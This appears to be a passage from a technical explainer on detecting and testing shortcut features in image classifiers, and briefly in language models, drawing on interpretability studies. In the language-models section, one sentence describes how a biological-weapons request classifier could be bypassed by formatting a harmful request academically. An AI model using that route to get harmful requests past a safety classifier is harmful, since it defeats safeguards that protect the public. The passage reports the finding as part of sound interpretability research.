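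Each of the six shortcuts was exposed by at least one method, but no method clearly exposed all six. Comparing neurons failed on the brightness shortcut because the relevant neurons' example pictures did not make the brightness obvious. PCX did better on this shortcut because a person could compare one prototype's pictures with another's.

The ECG result shows why a search should include normal predictions. Pahde and colleagues added noise to half of the recordings labelled with left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle. The noise was a constant high signal in the first second of one of the 12 ECG channels, or leads. SpRAy put these recordings into a separate cluster, but the cluster was so large that it looked like normal behaviour. PCX gave the noise its own prototype, which covered 50% of the test data, exactly the share that contained the noise.

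The pacemaker caused the opposite problem for PCX. No prototype for "enlarged heart" clearly represented pacemakers, but one neuron that seemed to respond to pacemakers and similar objects was highly relevant to every prototype. A person who looked only for differences between prototypes would have missed this neuron, so it is worth also checking the concepts that all prototypes share.

The results are less clear for vision transformers. Pahde and colleagues note that neurons in the last layer of these networks can have negative activations, so a strong activation does not simply mean that a concept is present. Clustering predictions and PCX both exposed the extra brightness in X-rays, but comparing neurons again failed to. For the digestive-tract pictures, the PCX prototypes differed in medically valid features and did not isolate a shortcut.

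These tests probably make the search look easier than it is. Pahde and colleagues planted some of the shortcuts and had labels for several others, so they knew what to look for. Someone without that information has to examine many clusters and neurons that turn out to be harmless.

### Finding the remaining examples

A cluster often contains only some of the pictures with a shortcut. Pahde and colleagues find more by training a concept activation vector (CAV) on the examples they already have. If h is the CAV and a(x) the activations for picture x, the picture's score is their dot product:

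score(x) = h · a(x)

A person checks the highest-scoring pictures, corrects their labels and retrains the CAV. Each round should improve the CAV's direction and so find more examples.

How well this works depends on the layer. In one network, the AUROC for telling X-rays with a pacemaker from those without one was 98% with the tenth convolutional layer and 70% with the fourth. Average precision, which is more sensitive to mistakes near the top of the list, was 87% for the tenth layer and 16% for the fourth. CAVs generally did better than the best single neuron. Some of the highest-scoring X-rays with no pacemaker label did contain pacemakers, so the method also found errors in the labels.

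This is a much faster way to find cartons with a watermark than looking through the whole class, but a person has to find the first one another way.

### Automating the search

All these methods still require people to inspect a lot of material. Inspecting the most suspicious classes first can reduce the work. Pahde and colleagues describe a version of SpRAy that ranks classes by how easily a linear rule can separate their clusters. The aeroplane class, which includes images with and without blue padding, would presumably rank high. A person still has to decide whether a cluster is a problem.

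*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (September 2026) proposes a rule that makes this judgement automatically for vision transformers. The rule uses a cross-layer transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but is trained to approximate part of the network's computation, using sparse features from the current and earlier layers. The transcoder's weights connect features in different layers, forming what the paper calls a concept circuit. These connections are the same for every picture, so they describe the model's general behaviour.

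To search a class for shortcuts, the researchers find the feature that most affects the class score. They then compare two numbers for every earlier feature: the weight of its connection to that feature, and how often the two are active in the same picture. The rule sorts the features as follows:

| Weight | Often active together | Rarely active together |
|---|---|---|
| High | Causal | Spurious |
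| Low | Common but not used | – |

Suppose "wheels" and "graffiti" both have high weights for "freight car", but wheels are active in 80% of freight-car pictures and graffiti in 5%. The rule would flag graffiti but not wheels. In the paper's results, the rule flagged graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird". An earlier study had found the same two shortcuts by having people inspect the candidates.

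The rule assumes that a real feature of a class is usually present and a shortcut is usually absent, but neither is always true. A folded sail is still evidence of a boat, even if most boats in the data have their sails up. And if half of the carton pictures have a watermark, the watermark and the carton will often be active together, so the rule could classify the watermark as causal. The researchers combined pictures from ImageNet and two other datasets to make this less likely, which helps only if the shortcut is rarer in the other datasets.

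False alarms are another risk. The paper explains that unrelated features that are rarely active together can still have a large weight between them, because many features share the same pathway through the network. It reduces this interference by multiplying each weight by how often the two features are active together. Disabling the ten most important concepts for each of 50 ImageNet classes, as ranked by the adjusted weights, reduced CLIP's accuracy from 60% to 22%. Choosing the ten concepts by the unadjusted weights reduced it only to 48%. This is good evidence that the adjusted weights identify important concepts in general, but weaker evidence for the rarely active concepts that the rule flags, where interference is most likely.

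The same paper also searches for shortcuts by comparing two groups of pictures. For a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds, it extracts one list of features used on pictures with water backgrounds and another of those used on pictures with land backgrounds. It assumes that features in both lists describe the birds and that the rest describe the background. Disabling the rest raised accuracy on waterbirds photographed on land from 48% to 71%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 95%. The method is simple and effective, but someone must already suspect the background and be able to sort pictures by it.

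In *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) automate a different part of the work, deciding what each neuron represents. SemanticLens collects the images that activate each neuron most and crops them to the relevant part. CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists describes the neuron. About 30 crops per neuron were enough for a stable average on ImageNet.

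CLIP represents text in the same space, so a user can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose averages are most similar to that word. The user can also list valid and spurious concepts separately, and SemanticLens compares every neuron with both lists. For a melanoma classifier, "irregular border" might be on the valid list and "ruler" on the spurious one. Concept relevances then show which of the matching neurons the model uses in its predictions.

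Neurons that match neither list are labelled "unexpected", and they can include shortcuts that nobody thought to list. A user can concentrate on the unexpected neurons that are highly relevant to a class and skip neurons that clearly match a valid concept. But each label is based on an average, and the average for a neuron that responds to both lesions and rulers could look like an ordinary lesion. The user would then skip that neuron. CLIP's assessment of the crops may also be wrong, since CLIP has shortcuts of its own.

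### Models trained without class labels

CLIP is a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers use as the basis for many others. Such models usually learn from huge datasets without labels for any particular task. A shortcut in a foundation model can affect every classifier built on it.

Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues looked for shortcuts in unsupervised models in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024). These models have no class score to explain, so they explained why a model represents two pictures as similar. Their method, BiLRP, divides the similarity score among pairs of features, one from each picture. If a pair of logos receives most of the score, the model represents the pictures as similar mainly because of the logos. The method works on parts of pictures, not named concepts, so a person has to interpret the result.

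One experiment tested a COVID-19 classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a medical version of CLIP. The data combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 X-rays from a mixed online collection. Accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. The classifier labeled every NIH X-ray correctly, but it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of the X-rays without it from the mixed collection. BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP represented pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because of writing on both images. This sign of a shortcut could be found without knowing which collection an X-ray came from.

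CLIP also used a logo in the corner to match pictures of garbage trucks, while two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the trucks. For pictures of fish, all three focused on the people holding the fish. The different results on the trucks suggest that the training method matters as well as the data. CLIP learns to match pictures with text, and writing and faces are often useful for that.

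The shortcuts had a moderate effect on accuracy, so the classifiers must have used other features too. When Kauffmann and colleagues added the logo to every truck picture, the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. On fish pictures that all contained people, with the classes rebalanced, accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins.

A detector of unusual inputs can also rely on a shortcut. Kauffmann and colleagues examined one that finds manufacturing defects by measuring how far a picture's pixels are from those of similar pictures without defects. Most of the anomaly score for an unusual picture came from the defect, but some came from fine detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing pictures, which smooths out such detail, the detector's F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.80, and the share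 of defects it missed rose from 4% to 26%.

### Language models

Researchers can run similar searches in language models, mostly using SAE features as concepts. *AudioSAE* (2026) describes two examples. Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on career biographies and separated features for gender from features for professional content. Removing the gender features made a classifier of the biographies more accurate. Bricken and colleagues trained a classifier on SAE features to recognise requests related to biological weapons, and found that it treated academic formatting as a sign that a request was harmless. Disabling the academic formatting feature made the classifier worse on their data, but relying on it meant that someone could get a harmful request past the classifier by formatting it academically.

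Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, present SAEfarer, a tool for this kind of inspection. For each feature, it displays passages that activate the feature, the classifier's mistakes on texts with the feature, and how the predicted probabilities change with the feature's strength. Users can also type their own text to see whether it activates the feature. In a classifier of news topics, one feature responds to sports statistics. If the classifier often mislabelled business articles with this feature as sport, a user would have reason to suspect a shortcut.

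Shortcuts in text can be so common that a search for outliers is unlikely to find them, because they are part of the model's normal behaviour, like the noise in the ECGs. *UNMASK* (2026) examined classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another. One pattern that favoured the answer "follows" was an overlap of more than two words between the sentences. It occurred in 88.5% of the training examples, and the study estimated its effect on the predicted probability at about 15 percentage points.

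The names of SAE features need particular care in language models. Researchers often find a feature for a behaviour by comparing texts that show the behaviour with texts that don't. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that many "reasoning" features chosen this way responded instead to wording typical of reasoning texts. The paper explains that an SAE can represent a recurring phrase with just one feature while dropping the more complex activity that accompanies it. A feature named "reasoning" may therefore be a shortcut based on wording, but a model may also seem to depend on wording more than it does, because the SAE has left out the rest of what the model uses.

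## Testing whether the model depends on a suspected feature

To confirm that a model depends on a suspected shortcut, a person has to change that feature, keep everything else the same, and check whether the model's answer changes. A plausible heatmap or cluster is not enough. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that heatmaps can suggest a shortcut even when the model does not use it.

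*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* used SpRAy to find a group of garbage-truck pictures with a watermark in the corner, and the heatmaps gave the watermark high relevance. But when the researchers added the watermark to every test picture from 100 ImageNet classes, the network's accuracy hardly changed. Adding a printed pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class instead made accuracy collapse. The garbage-truck heatmaps may still have been right, because the watermark could raise the "garbage truck" score without outweighing a clear view of another object.

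Lists of important concepts need the same check. In a language-model example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), removing the top-ranked SAE feature barely changed the probability of the answer "Turkish", but removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Inserting the feature

The most direct test is to add the feature to pictures of other classes, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they pasted the copyright tag onto a sports car. One car proves little, so Adebayo and colleagues define a spurious score over many pictures. They take pictures that lack the feature and that the model does not assign to the target class, which is the class that the feature accompanies in the training data. They then add the feature to each picture:

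spurious score = pictures that switch to the target class / pictures tested

In one of their datasets, the task is to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, and the shortcut is a hospital tag on X-rays of children before puberty. Suppose there are 200 untagged X-rays that a model doesn't label "pre-puberty", and 176 of them switch to that label when the tag is pasted on. The score is 176/200, or 0.88.

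Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and for all three features they tested (the tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background). They chose these thresholds to get clear cases for their experiments, so a score of 0.4 does not show that a model is normal. Scores are also less precise when they come from fewer pictures. With 200 pictures, the 95% confidence interval around 0.88 runs from about 0.83 to 0.92, so the true score could be below 0.85.

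A model can also use a feature and still get a low score if the feature rarely outweighs the rest of the image. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* trained ten networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colouring 20% of one digit's training images for each network. When every test image was coloured, accuracy fell from about 98% to below 30% for the networks trained with coloured 0s, 3s, 6s, 7s or 9s. The network trained with coloured 1s stayed above 50%, although SpRAy had clearly separated its coloured and uncoloured training images.

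Inserting a feature can change the prediction through the edit itself, because a pasted tag may cover part of the object or make the picture OOD. Pasting an irrelevant patch of the same size in the same place is a sensible control. If 60 of the 200 X-rays also switched to "pre-puberty" with a blank patch, the tag itself would account for only about 116 of the 176 switches.

Some features are hard to paste into pictures. For example, many ImageNet pictures of stoles, a kind of shawl, show them on mannequins, whose heads vary in position and angle. The researchers instead trained a CAV for the mannequin head and added it to the activations of pictures from 100 classes. At one layer, the average score of the correct class, scaled so that the largest score is 1, fell from 0.91 to 0.48, while the score for "stole" rose from 0.11 to 0.53. The network therefore uses this direction as evidence for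 a stole. But heatmaps for the CAV at that layer highlighted the stoles as well as the heads, so part of the effect may have come from the stole itself, which is a valid feature.

### Using real pictures of the feature alone

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) collected real photographs that show the feature but not the object, so they didn't need to edit images. They began with an ImageNet classifier trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. For each class, they found the directions in which the neurons' contributions to the class score varied most across the training pictures. One person reviewed ten directions per class, which took about 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

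The researchers then chose 100 of these features and searched OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, for pictures in which they contributed strongly. They kept 75 pictures per feature. Two people had to agree that each picture showed the feature but not the class, and at least two of four classifiers had to predict the class. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, includes bird feeders that classifiers label "hummingbird", graffiti labelled "freight car" and eucalyptus labelled "koala". Some of the bird feeders have bees on them, which are also an ImageNet class.

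To measure how much a model relies on a feature, Neuhaus and colleagues compare pictures of the feature alone with real test pictures of the class. Their AUC is the chance that the model assigns a higher class probability to a random real picture than to a random picture of the feature alone. A model that ignores the feature should score 1. The mean over the 100 features was 0.630 for the classifier used in the search and between 0.803 and 0.882 for three ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet. Training first on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which bird feeders and eucalyptus have their own classes, raised the score of one vision transformer from 0.850 to 0.917.

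These results are strong evidence that the features can make a classifier predict a class when the object is absent. They do not show how often this happens, because the researchers selected pictures that fooled classifiers. This also makes the four classifiers used in the selection look worse than others. The AUC measures only whether pictures with the object get higher probabilities than pictures without it. A model that gave every hummingbird 95% and every empty feeder 90% would have a perfect AUC while labelling all the feeders "hummingbird".

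### Removing the feature

The opposite test is to remove the feature from pictures of the target class. Erasing the copyright tag from a horse picture worked well because the tag was small and separate from the horse. But covering part of a picture can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to what was covered.

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out small squares in ImageNet pictures. A ResNet-50 soon changed its answers, even when the researchers covered the least relevant areas first. It labelled a partly covered flatworm "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares were black. As they covered more of the pictures, its answers shifted towards a few classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". If someone blacks out the carton watermark to test whether a model depends on it, the model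 might therefore still answer "carton" because of the black area, leading the tester to conclude wrongly that it doesn't depend on the watermark.

The obvious control for masking a suspected feature is to mask an irrelevant area of the same size, but this may show only that the test has failed. For the ResNet-50, masking the areas that an explanation method ranked highest changed the prediction about as often as masking random ones. Filling the masked area with realistic content seems better, but *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) warns that this can introduce its own artifacts. Jain and colleagues got more stable predictions by retraining the network on partly masked images, but the retrained network may not use the same shortcuts as the original.

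Vision transformers allow a cleaner test because they can run with some of a picture's patches, called tokens, missing. Jain and colleagues found that a transformer usually kept its answer even when large parts of the picture were missing. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, use this to look for shortcuts. They drop each of a picture's 196 tokens in turn and record how far the probability of the correct class falls. They then divide the average fall for tokens outside the object's bounding box by the average for tokens inside it. A ratio above 1 means the surroundings matter more than the object. A second ratio uses the largest fall in each area instead of the average.

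The two ratios can differ greatly. Suppose 76 tokens are inside the box, and dropping any one of them lowers the probability by 0.01. Of the 120 tokens outside, two contain a tag, and dropping either one lowers the probability by 0.12. Dropping any of the others has no effect. The average fall outside the box is 0.002, so the first ratio is 0.2, but the second, which uses the largest fall, is 12. The second ratio is therefore better for finding small tags.

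Neither ratio would isolate the carton watermark, because it covers both the box and its surroundings. Dropping one token at a time can also miss a large feature such as water, since the remaining tokens still show it. Other shortcuts have no region to remove, such as the slight colour or brightness shifts between medical scanners that Pahde and colleagues describe. They also note that masking an artifact can hide medically relevant content beneath it.

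### Suppressing the concept inside the network

If a search has linked the suspected feature to a neuron or an SAE feature, a person can set its activation to zero and run the rest of the network. This leaves the image unchanged, but the altered activations may be unlike any the network normally produces.

An SAE adds another problem because it only approximates the activations, so rebuilding them can itself change the model's output. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses two controls, one that rebuilds the activations without suppressing anything and one that suppresses a random feature. Suppose the probability of the correct class is 90% originally, 84% after rebuilding, 83% after suppressing a random feature and 60% after suppressing the suspected feature. Comparing 60% with 90% would overstate the suspected feature's effect, which is about 23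 points relative to the random-feature control.

Replacing activations with their average is a common alternative to setting them to zero, but the average has to come from similar pictures. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tested this on blocks of layers in a vision network, using controls that disturbed the activations equally strongly. On pictures 384 pixels wide, the measured effect of a block's content was 0.23 percentage points when the averages came from pictures of that size, but it disappeared when they came from 224-pixel pictures.

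If suppressing the concept doesn't change the model's predictions, the model may still depend on the suspected feature, since other neurons may carry the same information. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the SAE may also have no latent for that feature. A change in predictions is more convincing evidence of dependence if it is much larger for pictures with the feature than for pictures without it. If predictions change equally for both groups, the concept probably includes part of the object.

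### Comparing groups of pictures

Comparing the model's accuracy on pictures with and without the feature doesn't require editing the pictures. If a skin-cancer model recognises 95% of melanomas photographed with a ruler and 60% of those without one, there is good reason to suspect that it relies on the ruler. But the groups may differ in other ways. For example, doctors might use rulers mainly for large melanomas, which are easier to recognise.

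*UNMASK* therefore treats such differences in text classifiers only as a first screening. It then rewrites each text without the feature, uses a separate language model to check that the meaning is unchanged, and compares the classifier's probabilities on both versions. A feature passes if removing it lowers the probability of the suspected label by more than a set minimum and the average change is statistically significant.

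Group comparisons also need enough images that break the pattern. Delzer and Bender found that validation data can contain too few of them to choose reliably between models. If there are only five melanomas without a ruler and a model classifies four correctly, its accuracy is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 99%.

### Context or shortcut?

These tests can show that a model depends on a feature, but deciding whether it should requires knowledge of the task. Water in the background of a flamingo image is a borderline case. Unlike a copyright tag, water has a real connection to flamingos, which feed in it, and people also use such context to recognise things.

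Neuhaus and colleagues call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a model predict the class when the object is absent. Water is therefore harmful if the model labels a lake "flamingo" when no bird is present, but not if it only makes the model more confident about a visible flamingo. This distinction is useful, but it doesn't cover the opposite error, when a model fails to recognise a flamingo on dry land.

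Lapuschkin and colleagues' Fisher vector classifier relied heavily on context. It recognised boats mainly by the water, so boats that hid the water counted as evidence against the label "boat". It labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

Whether to correct the flamingo model depends on its purpose. Relying on water may be acceptable for sorting photographs from a lake where flamingos are the only large birds, but it would be a serious fault in a model meant to find escaped zoo flamingos, which could be anywhere. Pahde and colleagues describe a dermatologist's pen marks on the skin as a borderline case, since the marks have a medical meaning but do not cause the disease. They also note that a concept can be an artifact for one class and valid for another.

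### Retesting after a correction

After a correction, the same tests can show whether the model still depends on the feature. One correction is Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC), from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. Its projective version uses a CAV v of length 1 for the shortcut and the average activations z of pictures without it, and replaces each picture's activations a with

a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

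One version gives every picture the same, normal amount of the shortcut and leaves all directions perpendicular to the shortcut's direction unchanged, without retraining the network. Another adds the shortcut to training pictures of other classes and continues training, so that the shortcut no longer indicates one class.

A good correction may lower accuracy on ordinary test data, where the shortcut helps, so the researchers also tested the networks on pictures that all contained the shortcut. On the coloured digits, continued training brought accuracy close to its normal level of about 99%. On ImageNet pictures with the jigsaw pattern, accuracy recovered only to about 50%. As a control for the projective version, they projected out random directions, which made accuracy on the coloured digits considerably worse.

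A retest should not use the same CAV as the correction. If someone adds a CAV to the activations and then projects it out, the correction will appear to work whatever the CAV represents. In one experiment, researchers tried to remove a shortcut based on the rounded corners of pictures of stoles. All their examples showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the CAV represented the stole as well as the corners. At a later layer, the correction mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the relevance of the corners increased.

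Spurious ImageNet allows a more independent retest because its pictures are real. Neuhaus and colleagues used it to test SpuFix, which removes a spurious direction's positive contribution to the class score. SpuFix raised the mean AUC of the classifier used in the search from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Ordinary networks in the main comparison gained at most 0.025 in mean AUC. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports that suppressing one feature per class brought nearly as much improvement as SpuFix on seven ImageNet classes. The researchers had identified each feature from a single picture.

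## How often shortcut searches succeed

Examples such as the horse tag show that explanations can reveal a shortcut, but not how often a search would miss one. To measure that, researchers need models with known shortcuts and, ideally, searchers who don't know what those shortcuts are. A large test of this kind in 2022 was discouraging, and later results have been mixed.

### The test by Adebayo and colleagues

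Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. To make each faulty model, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a background blur to the training images of one class. They used the spurious score to confirm that the faulty models relied on the planted shortcut and that the normal models relied on none of the three.

They then tested heatmaps, TCAV and training-point ranking, which estimates how much each training picture influenced the model's result on a test picture. They used three measures of reliability:

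- **Known-signal detection** compares the faulty model's explanation of a picture containing the shortcut with an ideal explanation that gives the shortcut all the relevance. A high similarity is good.
- **Cause for concern** compares the faulty model's explanations with the normal model's on pictures without the shortcut. A high similarity is bad, because the explanations then give a person no reason to suspect the faulty model.
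- **False alarm** makes the same comparison on pictures that contain the shortcut. A high similarity is again bad, because a person could then conclude that the normal model uses the shortcut too.

For heatmaps, the score is a standard measure of visual similarity, close to 0 for unrelated pictures and 1 for identical ones. On hand X-rays with the tag, three of the four heatmap methods scored 0.65 to 0.67 for known-signal detection, so they highlighted the tag. But their false-alarm scores were 0.51 to 0.55, meaning the normal model's heatmaps often highlighted it too. All four methods performed poorly on the blur.

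The same three methods had cause-for-concern scores of 0.35 to 0.39. By the paper's rule of thumb, this is a weak similarity, so the faulty model's heatmaps differed from the normal model's even when no tag was present. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an unknown shortcut. That seems right in practice, since someone checking a single model has no normal copy to compare it with, and a difference between two heatmaps doesn't show what caused it.

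For TCAV, the concepts were parts of the hand that radiologists examine to judge bone age, such as the finger joints and the wrist. When the researchers added the tag or the stripe as a concept, TCAV detected that the faulty model relied on it. It did not detect the blur even when they added blur as a concept. With only the medical concepts, the scores of the faulty and normal models did not differ significantly for any of the three shortcuts. The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models look the same, but TCAV tests only the concepts it is given, and a score for "wrist" does not show whether a model relies on a tag. Adebayo and colleagues also found TCAV less prone to false alarms than heatmaps.

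Training-point ranking had a similar limitation. With a faulty model, more of the most influential training pictures contained the shortcut, even when the shortcut was a blur. But the user had to start from a test picture that contained the shortcut, and so had to know what to look for.

The researchers also asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the models might use shortcuts and did not warn the other. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model. The table gives the median ratings:

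| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who got the warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Their median rating was 2, compared with 4 for people who got the warning but no explanations. Without the warning, every type of explanation lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, which is neutral.

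The warning may have made people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. With TCAV, the faulty model's median was one point below the normal model's in both groups, and the warning lowered both medians by one point. Medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show whether this happened.

### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about shortcuts than these results suggest. They first criticised the three measures for using different units for different types of explanation, which prevents comparisons between heatmaps and concepts. The scores can also be hard to interpret. In a constructed example, ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 on the cause-for-concern measure, and heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.996.

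Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a faulty model. They worked with two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or noise over the whole picture. The test has four steps:

1. Train 100 models with the shortcut and 100 without it, each from a different random start.
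2. Use explanations from 70 models of each kind to train the classifier.
3. Show the classifier explanations of new pictures from the remaining 60 models.
4. Record how often it is right. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

They tested one heatmap method, one method for finding influential training pictures, and one that predicts from a model's activations which concepts are present. The table gives the classifier's accuracy:

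| Dataset and shortcut | Heatmaps | Influential training pictures | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 79.9% | 88.7% | 71.5% |
| dSprites, stripe | 83.1% | 88.1% | 70.7% |
| dSprites, noise | 71.7% | 79.5% | 74.4% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 67.5% | 59.5% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.6% | 86.7% | 72.0% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 98.7% | 70.3% | 56.9% |

Every score is above chance, but concepts did worst in five of the six rows. Cardozo and colleagues say this is probably because concept predictions contain far fewer numbers than a heatmap and should differ between faulty and normal models mainly when the shortcut is in the picture.

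Most surprisingly, on 3dshapes the classifier could identify the faulty models at least 98% of the time from heatmaps of pictures that neither contained the shortcut nor belonged to the class it accompanied. These heatmaps contained no obvious sign that a person could use. Even the concept predictions for such pictures gave an accuracy of 56% to 65% across the two datasets, and the researchers had no clear explanation for this.

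This does not refute the earlier study, because the classifier learned from 140 models labelled as faulty or normal, while a person checking a single model has no labelled examples. The faulty models it learned from also all had the same shortcut as the faulty ones in the test. Someone could build such a detector for a shortcut they can plant themselves, such as a hospital tag, but it would be little help with a shortcut nobody has thought of.

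### Named concepts and discovered concepts

Neither study tested PCX, SpRAy or sparse autoencoders, which look for patterns that nobody has named. Adebayo and colleagues call automatic concept discovery promising. One such method, ACE, cuts pictures into segments and clusters similar ones. They expect it to find a tag, which the cutting would isolate, but not a blur. PCX does not depend on segments, and Dreyer and colleagues found blur among the relevant concepts of ImageNet's "milk can" class.

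*Position* (2025), a paper about SAEs in language models, argues that a method can be poor at working with known concepts and still be good at discovering unknown ones. When researchers already had a concept in mind, simpler methods such as logistic regression and prompting detected it better than an SAE did. The paper attributes this to SAE features containing less information about any given concept than the original activations. It finds SAEs more useful for open questions, such as which concepts predict whether readers engage with a headline. If the same is true of image classifiers, tests with named concepts are weak evidence of how well a search for unnamed ones will work.

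Someone still has to pick the shortcuts out of a long list of discovered concepts. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) proposes using the model's mistakes to rank the list. It finds concepts by matrix factorisation, as CRAFT does, then uses gradients to estimate which changes to the activations would correct each mistake. Suppose a classifier relies on water to recognise waterbirds. It misses a waterbird on land, which strengthening the "water" concept would correct, and mistakes a landbird on a lake for a waterbird, which weakening the concept would correct. A concept that fits both patterns is a likely shortcut.

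The method needs class labels but no labels for the shortcut. It also needs pictures in which the shortcut leads to errors. If every waterbird in the data is on water and every landbird is on land, there are no such errors to learn from.

### People searching with discovered concepts

In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people can find shortcuts with automatically discovered concepts. They generated pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each built from eight blocks. The real difference between the animals is leg position. When the legs were ambiguous, the researchers also made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. They gave the two animals differently shaped blocks when the legs were clear. Changing one attribute at a time confirmed that the model used the legs most, then colour,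 then block shape. Background and posture had no consistent effect.

The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and recruited 240 people, of whom 192 remained after they excluded poor responses. Each participant saw one of three displays:

- a plain grid of 50 pictures, sorted by how confident the model was that they showed a Peeky or a Stretchy
- counterfactuals, which are versions of a picture altered step by step to change the model's answer
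- five discovered concepts, each shown as a set of pictures with the relevant regions highlighted.

Participants then said whether each of five attributes was relevant to the model. Calling the background relevant counted as an error, so the score includes false alarms. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Display | All | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
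| Plain grid | 80.8% | 85.9% | 59.2% | 93.0% | 95.8% | 70.4% |
| Counterfactuals | 84.5% | 100% | 82.3% | 90.3% | 79.0% | 71.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 45.8% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% | 32.2% |

People did much worse with concepts than with the plain grid, and worse than chance. Most dismissed colour, which the model used, and about four in five called the background relevant. Part of the problem was that the highlighting often covered the whole animal, which one participant complained could indicate colour, shape or rotation. The same participant noted that the background was not highlighted, so it is puzzling that so many people called it relevant.

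The test was difficult for concept-based explanations because Sixt and colleagues deliberately used attributes that occupy the same pixels, which highlighting cannot separate. The five concepts also correlated only weakly with the model's output (0.21 to 0.34), and the network's negative activations ruled out the kind of factorisation CRAFT uses. People did much better with CRAFT in Fel and colleagues' husky-or-wolf test, but they only had to predict the classifier's answers, not name the feature behind them.

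The plain grid did surprisingly well. It requires only predictions and no explanation method, so any study that claims a benefit for concepts or prototypes should include it. It was weakest on colour, where only 59% were right. Some participants rejected colour because they saw blue animals of both kinds. They expected a relevant feature to fit every picture, but the model used colour only as a tendency.

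Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, tested people on two concept bottleneck models, which score a list of concepts and then compute their answer from those scores alone. One, PIP-Net, had 100 to 200 part prototypes. The other, Post-hoc CBM, used CLIP to score 10 to 30 named concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak".

Six people looked through the concepts of both models on two datasets and marked those that seemed spurious. The researchers then deleted the marked concepts and retrained the edited models with a method called CBDebug. It gives more weight to pictures that break the link between a marked concept and the class, and adds the marked concepts to other training pictures. The table gives the accuracy at each stage on the worst group of pictures, such as waterbirds on land:

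| Model and dataset | Original | Concepts deleted | Retrained with CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net, Waterbirds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 79.4% |
| PIP-Net, MetaShift | 52.4% | 55.0% | 57.3% |
| Post-hoc CBM, Waterbirds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 51.9% |
| Post-hoc CBM, MetaShift | 84.5% | 73.9% | 89.3% |

CBDebug relied on the participants' choices, so the gains suggest they marked many of the right concepts. But the study did not count how many shortcuts they missed or valid concepts they marked by mistake. Deleting concepts from Post-hoc CBM made it worse, probably because it had few concepts and did not use most of the useful ones. Its results also varied widely between sessions, with a standard deviation of about 16 points on Waterbirds.

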